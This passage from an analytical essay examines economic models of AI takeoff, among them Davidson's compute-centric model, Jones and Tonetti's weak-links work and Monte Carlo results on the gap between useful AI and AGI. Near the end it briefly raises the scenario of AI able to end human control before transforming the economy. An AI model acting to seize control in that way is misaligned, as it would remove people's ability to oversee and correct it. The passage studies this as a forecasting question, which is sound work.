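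These results allow for large changes before AGI, but they mean that the share of tasks AI has taken over is a poor guide to growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a more recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. That fits the growth formula above, in which growth depends on how quickly people's share of tasks shrinks.

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth, and only one of them is about partial automation. In the first, AI can replace workers generally, so an economy can add workers by investing, just as it adds machines. More output pays for more AI workers and more research, which produce still more output. They write output as Y = A × K^β, where K is the physical inputs, including AI workers, and A grows through research. Using an existing estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they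 calculate that growth would keep accelerating if β were above 0.68, which means that doubling the physical inputs would raise output by at least about 60%.

Their second argument is that explosive growth is possible even without better technology. They estimate that enough computing power to match one human worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. If so, an economy that invested 20% of its output could add AI workers and other capital fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The estimate relies on a guess about how much computation the human brain performs. If the true figure were ten times higher, explosive growth would look unlikely at those prices, though falling prices could make up the difference.

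The third argument, the level effect, is the only one that could apply while people still do some of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it the least robust because they don't know what share of tasks will remain too expensive to automate, AI labour won't be infinite, and the increase in output could take many decades. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Much of that confidence comes from what they expect once AI can replace people generally, so it only weakly supports the claim that the world changes dramatically before then.

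GATE lets users choose between two extreme assumptions about workers. In the first, workers move freely to the tasks that AI can't yet do, which gives the exponents in the table. In the second, each worker can only ever do one task, so nobody moves to the remaining tasks and the exponent drops by 1. With half of tasks automated, the largest gain in T then falls from 8-fold to 4-fold if ρ = −0.5, and from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold if ρ = −2. Epoch AI calls the second assumption extremely conservative. The real economy is presumably between the two, and closer to the second if automation takes two years instead of twenty.

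GATE also holds general productivity constant, so AI raises output only by adding to labour. Because the model leaves out any effect of AI on research in medicine, materials or energy, it probably understates how much partial automation could raise output.

### The weak-links calculation

Jones and Tonetti find much smaller gains. They ask what would happen if AI performed, with infinite productivity, all the tasks that a remote worker could do at a computer. They assume that these tasks account for half of what workers earn, or a third of total output. With an elasticity of 0.3 (ρ = −2.3), total output would rise by 18%. Automating software alone in the same way would add less than 1%, since software makes up about 2% of the American economy.

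Much of the apparent conflict with Davidson comes from different inputs. Davidson treats cognitive tasks as part of nearly every job, including manual ones. Jones and Tonetti also leave the displaced workers idle. If those workers moved to the other half of human tasks, the same formula would give a gain of about 48% instead of 18%. Using Davidson's ρ of −0.5 while leaving them idle would give a gain of 125%. With both changes, output would roughly triple. The difference between the two results therefore comes mainly from ρ, and secondarily from what the displaced workers do next.

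Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They run it with two sets of inputs. In one, machines keep improving at the pace they have in American private business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but too late for anyone alive today to see much of the increase.

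They also try three assumptions about how automation ends: AI eventually does everything, some tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The three output paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so in this scenario people can learn almost nothing from output about whether full automation is coming.

With the other set of inputs, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth begins at 4.2% instead of 2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must always be done by people. (No real economy could have infinite income; the result means that feedback in the model is growing without limit.) The economy passes Davidson's 5% threshold decades before the last tasks are automated, even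 though the bottleneck is much tighter than in his model, so this takeoff is gradual and comes with clear economic warning.

Critics of the paper have mostly objected to its pace. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation sooner than Jones considers. It gives growth in 2040 under Jones's fastest scenario as 13%, but the March 2026 version of the paper gives 9.6%. Another post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. Both explanations can be right. Rapid automation can overcome a tight bottleneck, and someone who expects AGI within ten years is assuming a rate of automation far higher than any in Jones and Tonetti's historical data.

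### How tight are the bottlenecks?

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks AI can do and tasks it can't. Economists instead rely on estimates for capital and labour, because automation has usually meant machines replacing people. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from another review, along with recent estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. For AI research, Tadepalli uses 0.61.

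These differences look small, but they have large consequences.

| Source of the value | Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Exponent | Largest gain with half of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, main case | 0.30 | −2.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Low end of the range in Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.45 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Tadepalli, for AI research | 0.61 | −0.64 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Davidson, best guess | 0.67 | −0.5 | 3 | 8 |
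| High end of the range in Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.87 | −0.15 | 7.7 | 207 |

Erdil and Besiroglu write that only a ρ below about −2, which they consider outside the usual range, would block massive increases in output. Jones and Tonetti use a ρ below −2 in their main case. They argue that published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are too high to use as the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that are already automated, and they also automate new ones. The measured elasticity reflects both responses, but only the first depends on how well one task can make up for another, so the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the published figure. The argument is sound within their model and counts against Davidson's value, but it doesn't establish how much lower the elasticity should be.

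A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet information technology's share of income in American private business rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper. This is good evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below 1. It is weaker evidence for choosing between 0.3 and 0.67, because the share would tend to fall in either case.

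Their historical data allow a more direct comparison. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so people's share fell from 67% to 19%, a factor of 3.5. Over the same period, the productivity of labour, adjusted for its share of income, grew by 2.3% a year, or about 5.4-fold. With an elasticity of 0.3, the fall in people's share should have raised productivity about 6-fold, close to the actual growth, whereas with Davidson's 0.67 it should have raised it 44-fold. For 0.67 to be right, something else would have had to reduce productivity by a factor of eight, and it is hard to think what.

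This argument for tight bottlenecks is strong only if the automation figures are reliable. Jones and Tonetti obtained them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated in each period. They call this their "heroic measurement" and also test a case where the true rate of automation was only half as high. In that case, an elasticity of 0.67 implies a 6.6-fold rise and 0.3 implies a 2.5-fold rise, so Davidson's value fits better unless there were other large sources of productivity growth. We can't determine ρ from the history of automation until someone measures automation more carefully.

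Even a perfect historical estimate of the elasticity might not apply to AI, because an elasticity that fits small changes may be wrong for enormous ones. Past estimates come from moderate changes in the amounts of capital and labour, while the table of largest gains assumes that one kind of labour becomes unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that forecasts of explosive growth use economic models well outside the conditions in which they have been tested. The bottleneck might loosen if firms with almost free cognitive labour redesign their work to need fewer of the scarce tasks, or tighten if they run into limits that never mattered before.

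A single ρ may not describe the economy well. Epoch AI acknowledges that the relationships between real tasks could be much more complicated than GATE allows, and that new tasks could appear as automation proceeds. Some bottlenecks may be easy to work around and others nearly impossible. How much output rises before AGI would then depend on which tasks AI learns last, as well as how many are left. If the last tasks are minor, most of the gain could arrive early even if the average elasticity is low.

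Until AGI, some tasks are still left to people, and those tasks limit output just as they did with earlier machines. Unlike those machines, AI may well do everything eventually, but that argument is a weaker reply on this point because the bottlenecks would disappear only at AGI. For AI's generality to matter sooner, it has to make automation faster or make the remaining tasks less important.

Output is also an incomplete measure of AI's effects, because AI could change the world drastically before AGI while adding very little to output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, but that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. Damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. Someone could use AI that is superhuman at software engineering but unremarkable at most other work to attack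 the financial system or a virology laboratory.

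## How often the simulations transform the world before AGI

Sarma and colleagues say that the world changes substantially before AGI under "many parameterizations" of Davidson's model. Epoch AI has run the model 10,000 times with different inputs, and whether the results support "many" depends mostly on what "transformed" means. The claim is true of practically every run that reaches AGI under the mildest definition, because the model's assumptions guarantee it, and of about half under a more demanding one.

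### How the runs differ

A Monte Carlo analysis runs the model many times, drawing a random value for each input each time. Davidson chose three values for most inputs: a best guess, a "conservative" value that slows takeoff and an "aggressive" value that speeds it up. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. If the best guess were 10 and the aggressive value 1,000, a draw between 10 and 100 would be as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. No draw falls outside the range he chose, so the runs can't show what would happen if the true value did.

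For AGI's training requirement, Davidson instead uses the probability distribution in Bio Anchors, with two changes. He assumes that AGI takes ten times as much computing to train as the "transformative AI" in Cotra's forecast, and he lowers from 10% to 4% the chance that it takes more computing than evolution did.

Some of the inputs are correlated. In runs where spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research usually does too. A higher training requirement for AGI tends to come with a wider effective FLOP gap and slower growth in investment. Davidson suspects he made these correlations too strong, which would make the extreme results more extreme.

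The program also rejects draws that imply AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development, since these conflict with what AI could do at the time. It then redraws every input except the AGI requirement, because Bio Anchors had already accounted for the limits of existing AI and redrawing the requirement would count that evidence twice. This rule excludes runs that combine a low AGI requirement with a wide gap, since 20%-AI would already have existed in them. The median gap therefore falls from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 (from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold), and the typical run-up gets shorter.

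### How long the run-up lasts

Half of the runs reach 100%-AI by 2043, and *Monte Carlo analysis*, Epoch AI's page of results, gives an 89% chance of reaching it before 2100. The earliest 1% of runs reach it by late 2025, which did not happen. The table shows how long AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in the runs that reach 100% before 2100.

| Share of runs with a shorter takeoff | Tasks in the general economy | Tasks in software and hardware research |
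|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 10% | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 14.6 years |
| 99% | 28 years | 30.7 years |

The median of 2.9 years is shorter than the best-guess run's five years. Davidson attributes the difference to the narrower median gap and to runs in which AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The table omits runs in which AI passes 20% but doesn't reach 100% by 2100, so it probably understates how common very long takeoffs are.

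The spread matters more for the RAND claim than the median does. With inputs that Davidson considers plausible, one run in ten takes less than ten months and one in ten takes more than twelve years, which are very different situations for anyone who has to respond. If "less distinct" means that the model's run-ups are all about the same length, the simulations contradict the claim.

### World output in the last ten years

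To gauge how much the world has changed by each of four points before 100%-AI, Davidson reports how fast three quantities are growing at that point. The doubling times below are medians over the runs, and the growth rates in the third column follow from them.

| Years before 100%-AI | World output doubles in | Yearly growth of output | FLOP per dollar doubles in | Software doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
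| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

Ten years before 100%-AI, the economy looks normal. Five years before, it is growing faster than the world economy ever has over a sustained period, and two years before, it is growing about ten times as fast as it does today. If we interpolate between these points, growth passes 5% roughly eight years before 100%-AI, 20% about three years before, and 30% a little over two years before. One year before 100%-AI, output is about 3.8 times its level nine years earlier, whereas steady growth of 3% would have made it 1.3 times as large.

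Two years before 100%-AI, output is growing faster than 33% a year in half of the runs. So if a transformed world is one where growth has reached 30% at least two years before AGI, slightly more than half of the runs qualify. Many more qualify if one year is enough. In perhaps a third of the runs, AI can't yet automate even 20% of tasks two years before it can automate all of them, and those runs are unlikely to show much growth that early.

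The mildest threshold, AI adding about $5 trillion a year, hardly needs a simulation. By the formula for the smallest gain, automating 20% of tasks gives the economy at least 25% more of every cognitive task. Even if nobody builds extra machines or buildings, ρ is −0.5 for capital as well, and unlimited AI could raise output only sixfold, output rises by about 14%, well over $5 trillion. If the limit were twofold, output would still rise by more than 6%.

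The model therefore passes this threshold at about the time of 20%-AI, whether AGI arrives three months or thirty years later. This result comes from assumptions built into every run, such as the immediate use of AI, so counting runs adds no evidence for it.

### Christiano's test on the median figures

Applying Christiano's test (a complete four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling) requires guessing the growth rate between the four dates in the table. The simplest guess is that the rate rises by a constant percentage each year from one date to the next.

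Between two years and one year before 100%-AI, output would then rise by about 77%, which falls short of a doubling. If growth keeps accelerating at the same pace after that, the first one-year doubling begins about 1.8 years before 100%-AI. The four years that count therefore run from 5.8 years before to 1.8 years before. Output grows by about 7% up to the five-year mark, by 64% over the next three years, and by 5% in the last two months:

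1.07 × 1.64 × 1.05 ≈ 1.84

Output grew by 84% over the four years, less than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. Growth averaged about 16.5% a year, close to the 19% needed to double. On the same path, the first complete four-year doubling ends about three months after the one-year doubling begins, so if the final surge came a few months later, the takeoff would count as slow.

Other ways of filling in the gaps give similar results. If the growth rate rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, output grows by 92% in the four years. If the doubling time falls by a constant amount, output grows by 74%. Christiano also expects output to double over eight years before it first doubles in two. The median figures fall further short of that, with output growing by about 70% over the eight years.

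This path is a composite, however, and no single simulation produced it. Davidson calculates the median separately for each quantity, and the median run may change from one date to the next. The composite can therefore behave differently from most of the simulated histories.

That may have happened here. *Monte Carlo analysis* gives the "probability of slow takeoff" as 74%. "Slow" here most likely refers to Christiano's test, because that test gives a yes or no for each run, though Davidson also uses the word for successive doubling times with a ratio of 2 or less. If it does refer to Christiano's test, about three-quarters of the runs are slow even though the composite is barely fast.

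A figure of 74% would be good support for the word "many", because in most runs the world economy would double over four years before the really explosive growth begins. But it would support the gradualists specifically. The test would put about three runs in one class for every one in the other, so it would distinguish the two kinds of takeoff rather than show that they are the same.

### Which inputs matter most

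Davidson also measured how much the results change when each input moves from its conservative to its aggressive value while the others stay fixed. He ranks the most important inputs for takeoff speed as follows:

1. The training requirement for AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much researchers get in each other's way.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is for AI to automate AI research than the general economy.
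6. How strongly the tasks that people still do hold back research.
7. How far developers can make up for a smaller training run by giving AI more time to think.

The AGI requirement ranks first partly because it limits the gap. If AGI needs only a thousand times more effective compute than the largest run so far, the gap can't be more than a thousandfold. A low requirement also leaves developers more room to raise the largest run's share of the world's chips after 20%-AI.

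Sarma and colleagues write that the inputs Davidson adds to Bio Anchors, particularly the rate and ceiling of AI's automation of research tasks, "dominate the output". Those inputs do matter, and the fifth and sixth in the list are close to them, but Davidson puts the AGI requirement first, which comes from Bio Anchors.

The ranking is also limited as evidence for the RAND claim because it ranks inputs by their effect on the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, not by their effect on whether the world is transformed. An input can have little effect on that time but a large effect on world output. The bottleneck in ordinary goods and services is a likely example, since a tighter one would slow growth throughout the economy but barely affect AI research.

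Changing one input at a time can also mislead. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft points out that an input's effect may depend on the values of the others. The reviewer asks for each input's average effect over all values of the others, the effects of changing inputs in pairs, and the correlation between each input and the results across the Monte Carlo analysis. This would help with the first two inputs, for example, because widening the gap makes a large difference when AGI is hard to train, but there is no room to widen it when AGI is easy to train. Epoch AI calls the published version a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

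The same reviewer thinks Davidson's gap is probably too narrow. Several of Davidson's arguments only set a minimum, such as the difference in training compute between the language tests that AI passes early and those it passes late. Davidson averages these minimums with his other estimates, but if the gap must be at least two orders of magnitude by one argument and at least four by another, it must be at least four. Tasks that AI has to learn by trial and error may need four more. A gap of eight orders of magnitude would give the world much more time to change before AGI, which would support the RAND claim. Yet the reviewer also sees a good chance of a takeoff much faster than Davidson's, because a new algorithmic trick could take AI the rest of the way to AGI in a way the model can't represent.

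### What the code assumes about easy and hard tasks

The model's code calculates the training required for each level of automation from two inputs, the AGI requirement and the gap. It divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale and places each level a fixed number of steps below AGI. The last two columns of the table give the effective FLOP required under Davidson's best guess and in a case where AGI requires a thousand times as much but 20%-AI requires no more.

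| Share of tasks | Steps below AGI | AGI at 10³⁶, gap of 10⁴ | AGI at 10³⁹, gap of 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 4 | 10³³·⁷ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 7 | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10³¹·¹ | 10³⁰·⁵ |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁹·⁵ |
| Start of automation | 10.5 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸·⁵ |

Making the hardest tasks harder in the model also makes the easiest ones easier. In the last column, AI can automate 5% of tasks with less than a tenth of the training it needs in the best-guess case. It also reaches the 6% that triggers wake-up about two and a half years earlier, so investment surges earlier too. This is hard to justify, because there is no new reason to think the easy tasks are easier. Suppose someone comes to believe that language models can do a fifth of all cognitive work but that the rest will take enormous amounts of trial-and-error training. They have learned only about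 the difficult tasks, but the model also lowers the training requirement for the simple ones.

There is a reasonable case for the link. If tasks above the 20% level are close together in difficulty, tasks below it may well be too, and a single rule for the whole range is convenient. But the choice noticeably affects the results. With the early levels held in place and AGI at 10³⁹, the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI is about 11 years, compared with 8.6 years in the original code.

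For the RAND claim, this means some of the early change in wide-gap runs comes from the spacing rule. These runs have a longer run-up, as expected, but they also start automation and investment earlier, and no evidence about easy tasks supports that earlier start. Narrow-gap runs have the opposite problem, because the code makes the first few per cent of tasks harder to automate and so delays any effect AI would have had by doing them.

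Whatever makes the gap wide may also affect other inputs. If the gap is wide because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, so that automating each further task takes a much better system, the same difficulty would probably make it harder for plentiful AI labour on some tasks to make up for scarce human labour on others. Widening the gap alone brings AGI forward, but raising it to 10⁷ while also tightening the research bottleneck from −0.5 to −1.25 and removing the option of more thinking time delays AGI and slows takeoff. Tighter bottlenecks would also mean less growth before AGI. The correlations Davidson describes as most important don't include one between the gap and the bottlenecks, so the runs with long takeoffs may overstate how much output rises during takeoff.

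Problems like these don't show up in a count of runs, because the 10,000 runs vary the inputs but use the same equations. "Many parameterizations" therefore means many versions of one model. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, and warns that the assumed equations "could just be completely off". The reviewer's suggestions include starting the model in 2012 to see whether it predicts the next ten years of AI progress, and identifying its earliest surprising predictions and waiting to see whether they come true.

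According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 post that revisits the model, training an AI system to a given level in 2024 took about a tenth of the physical compute that it took in 2022, so software efficiency doubled roughly every seven months. In the model's median figures, software doesn't improve that fast until less than two years before 100%-AI, when world output is growing by more than 33% a year. Actual world output grew at its usual rate between 2022 and 2024. The comparison is rough, because Davidson deliberately assumed slower software progress for AGI than researchers see on particular tests. Still, it suggests that very fast progress in algorithms can happen without the economic growth that accompanies it in the model.

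### Whether the RAND sentence follows

The sentence by Sarma and colleagues is a defensible description of the model. In nearly every run that reaches AGI, AI adds trillions of dollars a year to output before then, and in about half of the runs the economy is growing at ten times its present rate two years before AGI. "Many" is therefore fair, but it is unclear which of these results "substantially transformed" refers to.

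The sentence is about "the world", though, and Davidson thinks the model's growth figures are too high because it assumes no delay in using AI. As a rough guide, suppose that people put every AI system to use two years later than in the model, and that nothing else changes. Output would then be growing at 33% a year when 100%-AI arrives, the model's figure for two years earlier. With a five-year delay, the rate would be about 9%, and with a ten-year delay it would be 3%, the same as now. So the claim holds only if the delay is short, and the model can't be used to predict the delay because it assumes there is none.

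Davidson compares the date when AI is actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy with the date when AI could kill everyone if it wanted to. Because of delays, he expects the time between them to be many years shorter than in his model, and "plausibly negative". If it is negative, AI will be able to end human control before it has changed the economy very much, which is close to what people who expect a rapid takeoff have been predicting.

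A more recent model, by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), gives smaller effects for partial automation. Their working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models the economy from 2026 to 2030. Workers whose tasks AI takes over have to search for jobs in other occupations, which Davidson's model leaves out. In the most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year, far above Davidson's 5% threshold but below his 20% one. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. An economy in which AI does nearly half of the cognitive work would surely count as transformed in the ordinary sense, so the RAND claim can hold without Davidson's highest growth figures, but only if people hand over that much work before AGI arrives.

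Sarma and colleagues cite Davidson to support their view that AI will spread quickly through the economy, on the grounds that partial automation creates feedback that speeds up later adoption. Davidson's model doesn't support this argument. Its feedback speeds up research and investment, and because adoption is immediate from the first step of every run, there is no adoption delay for the feedback to shorten.

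## When the step from useful AI to AGI is short

AI can transform the world before AGI only if people have time to put it to use. Davidson's definition of 20%-AI allows companies up to a year to adjust, but in a tenth of the main simulations 100%-AI follows within ten months. In those simulations, a company that began adjusting on the first day might still be adjusting when AGI arrived, and hardly anyone would have felt the effects of the earlier AI.

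How long the run-up lasts depends largely on the effective FLOP gap, the extra training that AGI needs compared with 20%-AI.

### How wide the gap might be

Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, with a range of one to eight. He says the evidence for these figures is weak, and it points in several directions.

Existing AI limits how large the gap between useful AI and AGI can be. Davidson judged that a system trained with 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest run at the time, still couldn't readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. If AGI takes 10³⁶, the gap between that 20% threshold and AGI must be under nine orders of magnitude.

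The differences between model generations suggest a gap of about five orders of magnitude between 20%-AI and AGI. OpenAI's GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, and Davidson guesses that going from 20%-AI to AGI might take two more improvements of that size. Language models also seem likely to pass some tests with about four orders of magnitude less training than they need for other tests. Davidson expects the gap between 20%-AI and AGI to be wider than four orders of magnitude because real jobs vary more than language tests do.

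Comparisons between brains suggest a much narrower gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. If that relationship held for a brain ten times as large (Davidson admits this is a heroic extrapolation), the increase would add about 120 points, which seems enough to get from 20%-AI to AGI. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, takes 100 times the compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and tripling both a model's size and its data takes about ten times the compute. If chimps couldn't do 20% of our tasks even if evolution had shaped them for those tasks, the gap might be only one order of magnitude.

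Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a far lower return on compute. It estimates, partly by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams, that ten times the effective compute improves an AI system by about one human standard deviation. A standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so 120 points would take eight orders of magnitude instead of one or two. The post describes its method as messy, and nobody knows how many "points" separate 20%-AI from AGI. But its estimate draws on the performance of AI systems, while the brain argument has to assume that AI systems improve with size as animals do.

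The brain argument also treats ability as a single scale, but AI's abilities are very uneven. AI does best where training data is plentiful, memorising helps, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. It might therefore become able to do a fifth of all cognitive work while still being far from able to do the rest. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a precedent: people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating everything. Training requirements could also differ widely between tasks. If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from examples that take ten seconds each, but needs examples that take a month for the others, the longer examples take more than five orders of magnitude more time.

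The difficulty of partly automating a job, by contrast, narrows the gap between 20%-AI and AGI. The tasks in a job are closely connected, and one person with the full context usually does them all. Handing a fifth of them to a machine means reorganising the work, which normally takes decades. AI that needs so much reorganisation doesn't count as 20%-AI, because companies couldn't adjust within a year. By the time it does count, it may be close to doing whole jobs. The gap is then shorter because 20%-AI arrives later, even though AI improves no faster. This still counts against the RAND claim, since AI could become very capable but change little until just before AGI.

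Davidson thinks a gap below two fits badly with how AI has improved with scale, and a gap much above five fits badly with the brain evidence. The brain evidence doesn't account for AI's uneven strengths, so the wide end of his range probably deserves more weight than the narrow end, though a gap of two is still plausible enough to matter.

### Crossing a narrow gap with money

Developers could cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two to three years through investment alone, even if AI did not speed up research. Much of the increase would come from using a bigger share of the world's chips for one training run.

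Suppose the largest run uses 1% of the world's chips when 20%-AI arrives. If that share triples every year, it reaches 10% in about two years, which covers half the gap on a log scale. Over the same period, extra spending, cheaper computing and better algorithms multiply effective compute by about five at the rates in Davidson's toy calculation. The remaining doubling takes less than another year.

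If the largest run had already been using 10% of the world's chips, the same gap would have taken five or six years to cross. A determined company or government could move existing chips to a single project quickly, because it wouldn't need to build a factory, but it could do this only once. That is why a gap of four takes about eight years in the toy calculation, more than twice as long as a gap of two.

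### If AGI is easier to train

Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed for AGI, 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, is higher than many people's, so Davidson repeated the Monte Carlo analysis with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP. The table gives the number of years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI in runs that finish before 2100.

| Share of runs with a shorter run-up | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
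|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 |

The median date for 100%-AI also moves earlier, from 2043 to 2033. Long run-ups shrink the most, because the gap can't be wide if AGI needs relatively little compute. If 10²⁷ effective FLOP isn't enough for 20%-AI and 10³¹ is enough for AGI, the gap is less than four orders of magnitude, so Davidson's best guess for the gap becomes the maximum. He has difficulty getting the model to produce a run-up of more than ten years unless AGI takes at least 10³⁸ effective FLOP.

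When takeoff is measured on AI research tasks instead, the median falls only from 4.3 years to 3.7, and the fastest tenth of runs don't get any faster. If AGI is easier to reach, the main effect is that the rest of the economy gets less warning.

These runs still meet the weakest test for a transformed world, because AI's first large effects are immediate in the model. But if people took two years to put a new system to work, more than half of the runs would reach 100%-AI before anyone had made much use of 20%-AI. Davidson's own estimate of the chance that the run-up takes less than a year rises from about 25% to 40% with the lower requirement.

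### What has changed since 2023

Several of Davidson's inputs now look too low. The table compares recent measurements with the growth rates he assumed for the period after wake-up, when investment surges. A figure of 3 means the quantity triples each year.

| Input | Davidson's assumption | Recent rate | Effect on the run-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 1.4 | about 3 | shorter |
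| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | none |
| World spending on computing | 1.2 | 1.7 | shorter while it lasts |
| Largest run's share of the world's chips | 2 to 3 | about 1 | longer |
| Physical compute in the largest run | 3 to 5 | 5 | slightly shorter |

The biggest difference is in algorithms, which is also the least certain row. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms and 1.3 for hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 for algorithms, and *The Closing Window* (2026) lists estimates from 3 to 60. Direct comparisons don't narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute and finds yearly gains that differ by a factor of 16.

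Faster algorithmic progress doesn't necessarily mean higher returns to research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency about 1.07 times (with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52), close to Davidson's 1.25. If so, algorithms have improved quickly mainly because developers have increased their research effort so much, and AI researchers would contribute about as much as Davidson assumed.

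*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the measured algorithmic gains may come from larger training runs, because some improvements help much more at large scale. If so, algorithmic progress would slow whenever compute growth did. Davidson's model treats the two as separate, so it would overstate how much research alone can improve AI.

Epoch AI finds that the physical compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Multiplying by 3 for algorithmic progress gives 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, compared with 4.4-fold in the toy calculation. At 15-fold a year, developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in 3.4 years and a gap of two in 20 months, with no help from AI beyond what the measured rates already include.

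Developers probably can't keep increasing training compute at the recent pace for long. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The largest run's share of the world's chips hasn't been growing rapidly either. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power behind frontier training grows 2.4-fold a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold. Developers could therefore still make part of the one-off increase that makes a narrow gap so quick to cross, but they haven't been doing so.

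It is also smaller than it was. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and customers together. To reach Davidson's cap of 10% for a single run, OpenAI would have had to stop most of its other work. OpenAI and Anthropic can still raise their share by growing faster than the industry. If the two started with 20% of the total and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

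After that, quadrupling would require global capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. This gives the RAND claim some support that doesn't come from Davidson's equations. Either AGI arrives before the spare chips run out, or its developers need that faster growth to pay for the remaining scale-up, or progress slows.

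The present boom therefore shortens the run-up only if it is still going when AI reaches 20%. A gap of four would take about six years to close if spending and hardware fell back to the rates Davidson assumed, the largest run's share of chips stayed fixed, and algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year. It would take longer if algorithmic progress also slowed.

Investment has also come early. Davidson expected it to surge once AI could readily do work worth about $3 trillion a year. Yet spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year. AI may already have reached Davidson's threshold by then, since it could be capable of far more work than customers pay for. Early investment makes AGI arrive sooner, but it also makes the run-up longer because less of the increase in investment is left to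 happen during it.

The largest possible gap also shrinks as training compute grows. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year from 2020 to 2025, that run is equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Assuming Grok 4 falls short of 20%-AI, the gap can be at most seven orders of magnitude if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, and only about two if it takes 10³¹. Someone who still believes the lower figure should expect a very short run-up to AGI. But the reasoning also works in reverse, as Davidson points out in his case for a slow takeoff. Anyone confident that the gap is at least four orders of magnitude should conclude that AGI takes 10³³ FLOP or more.

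### Slower takeoff, earlier AGI

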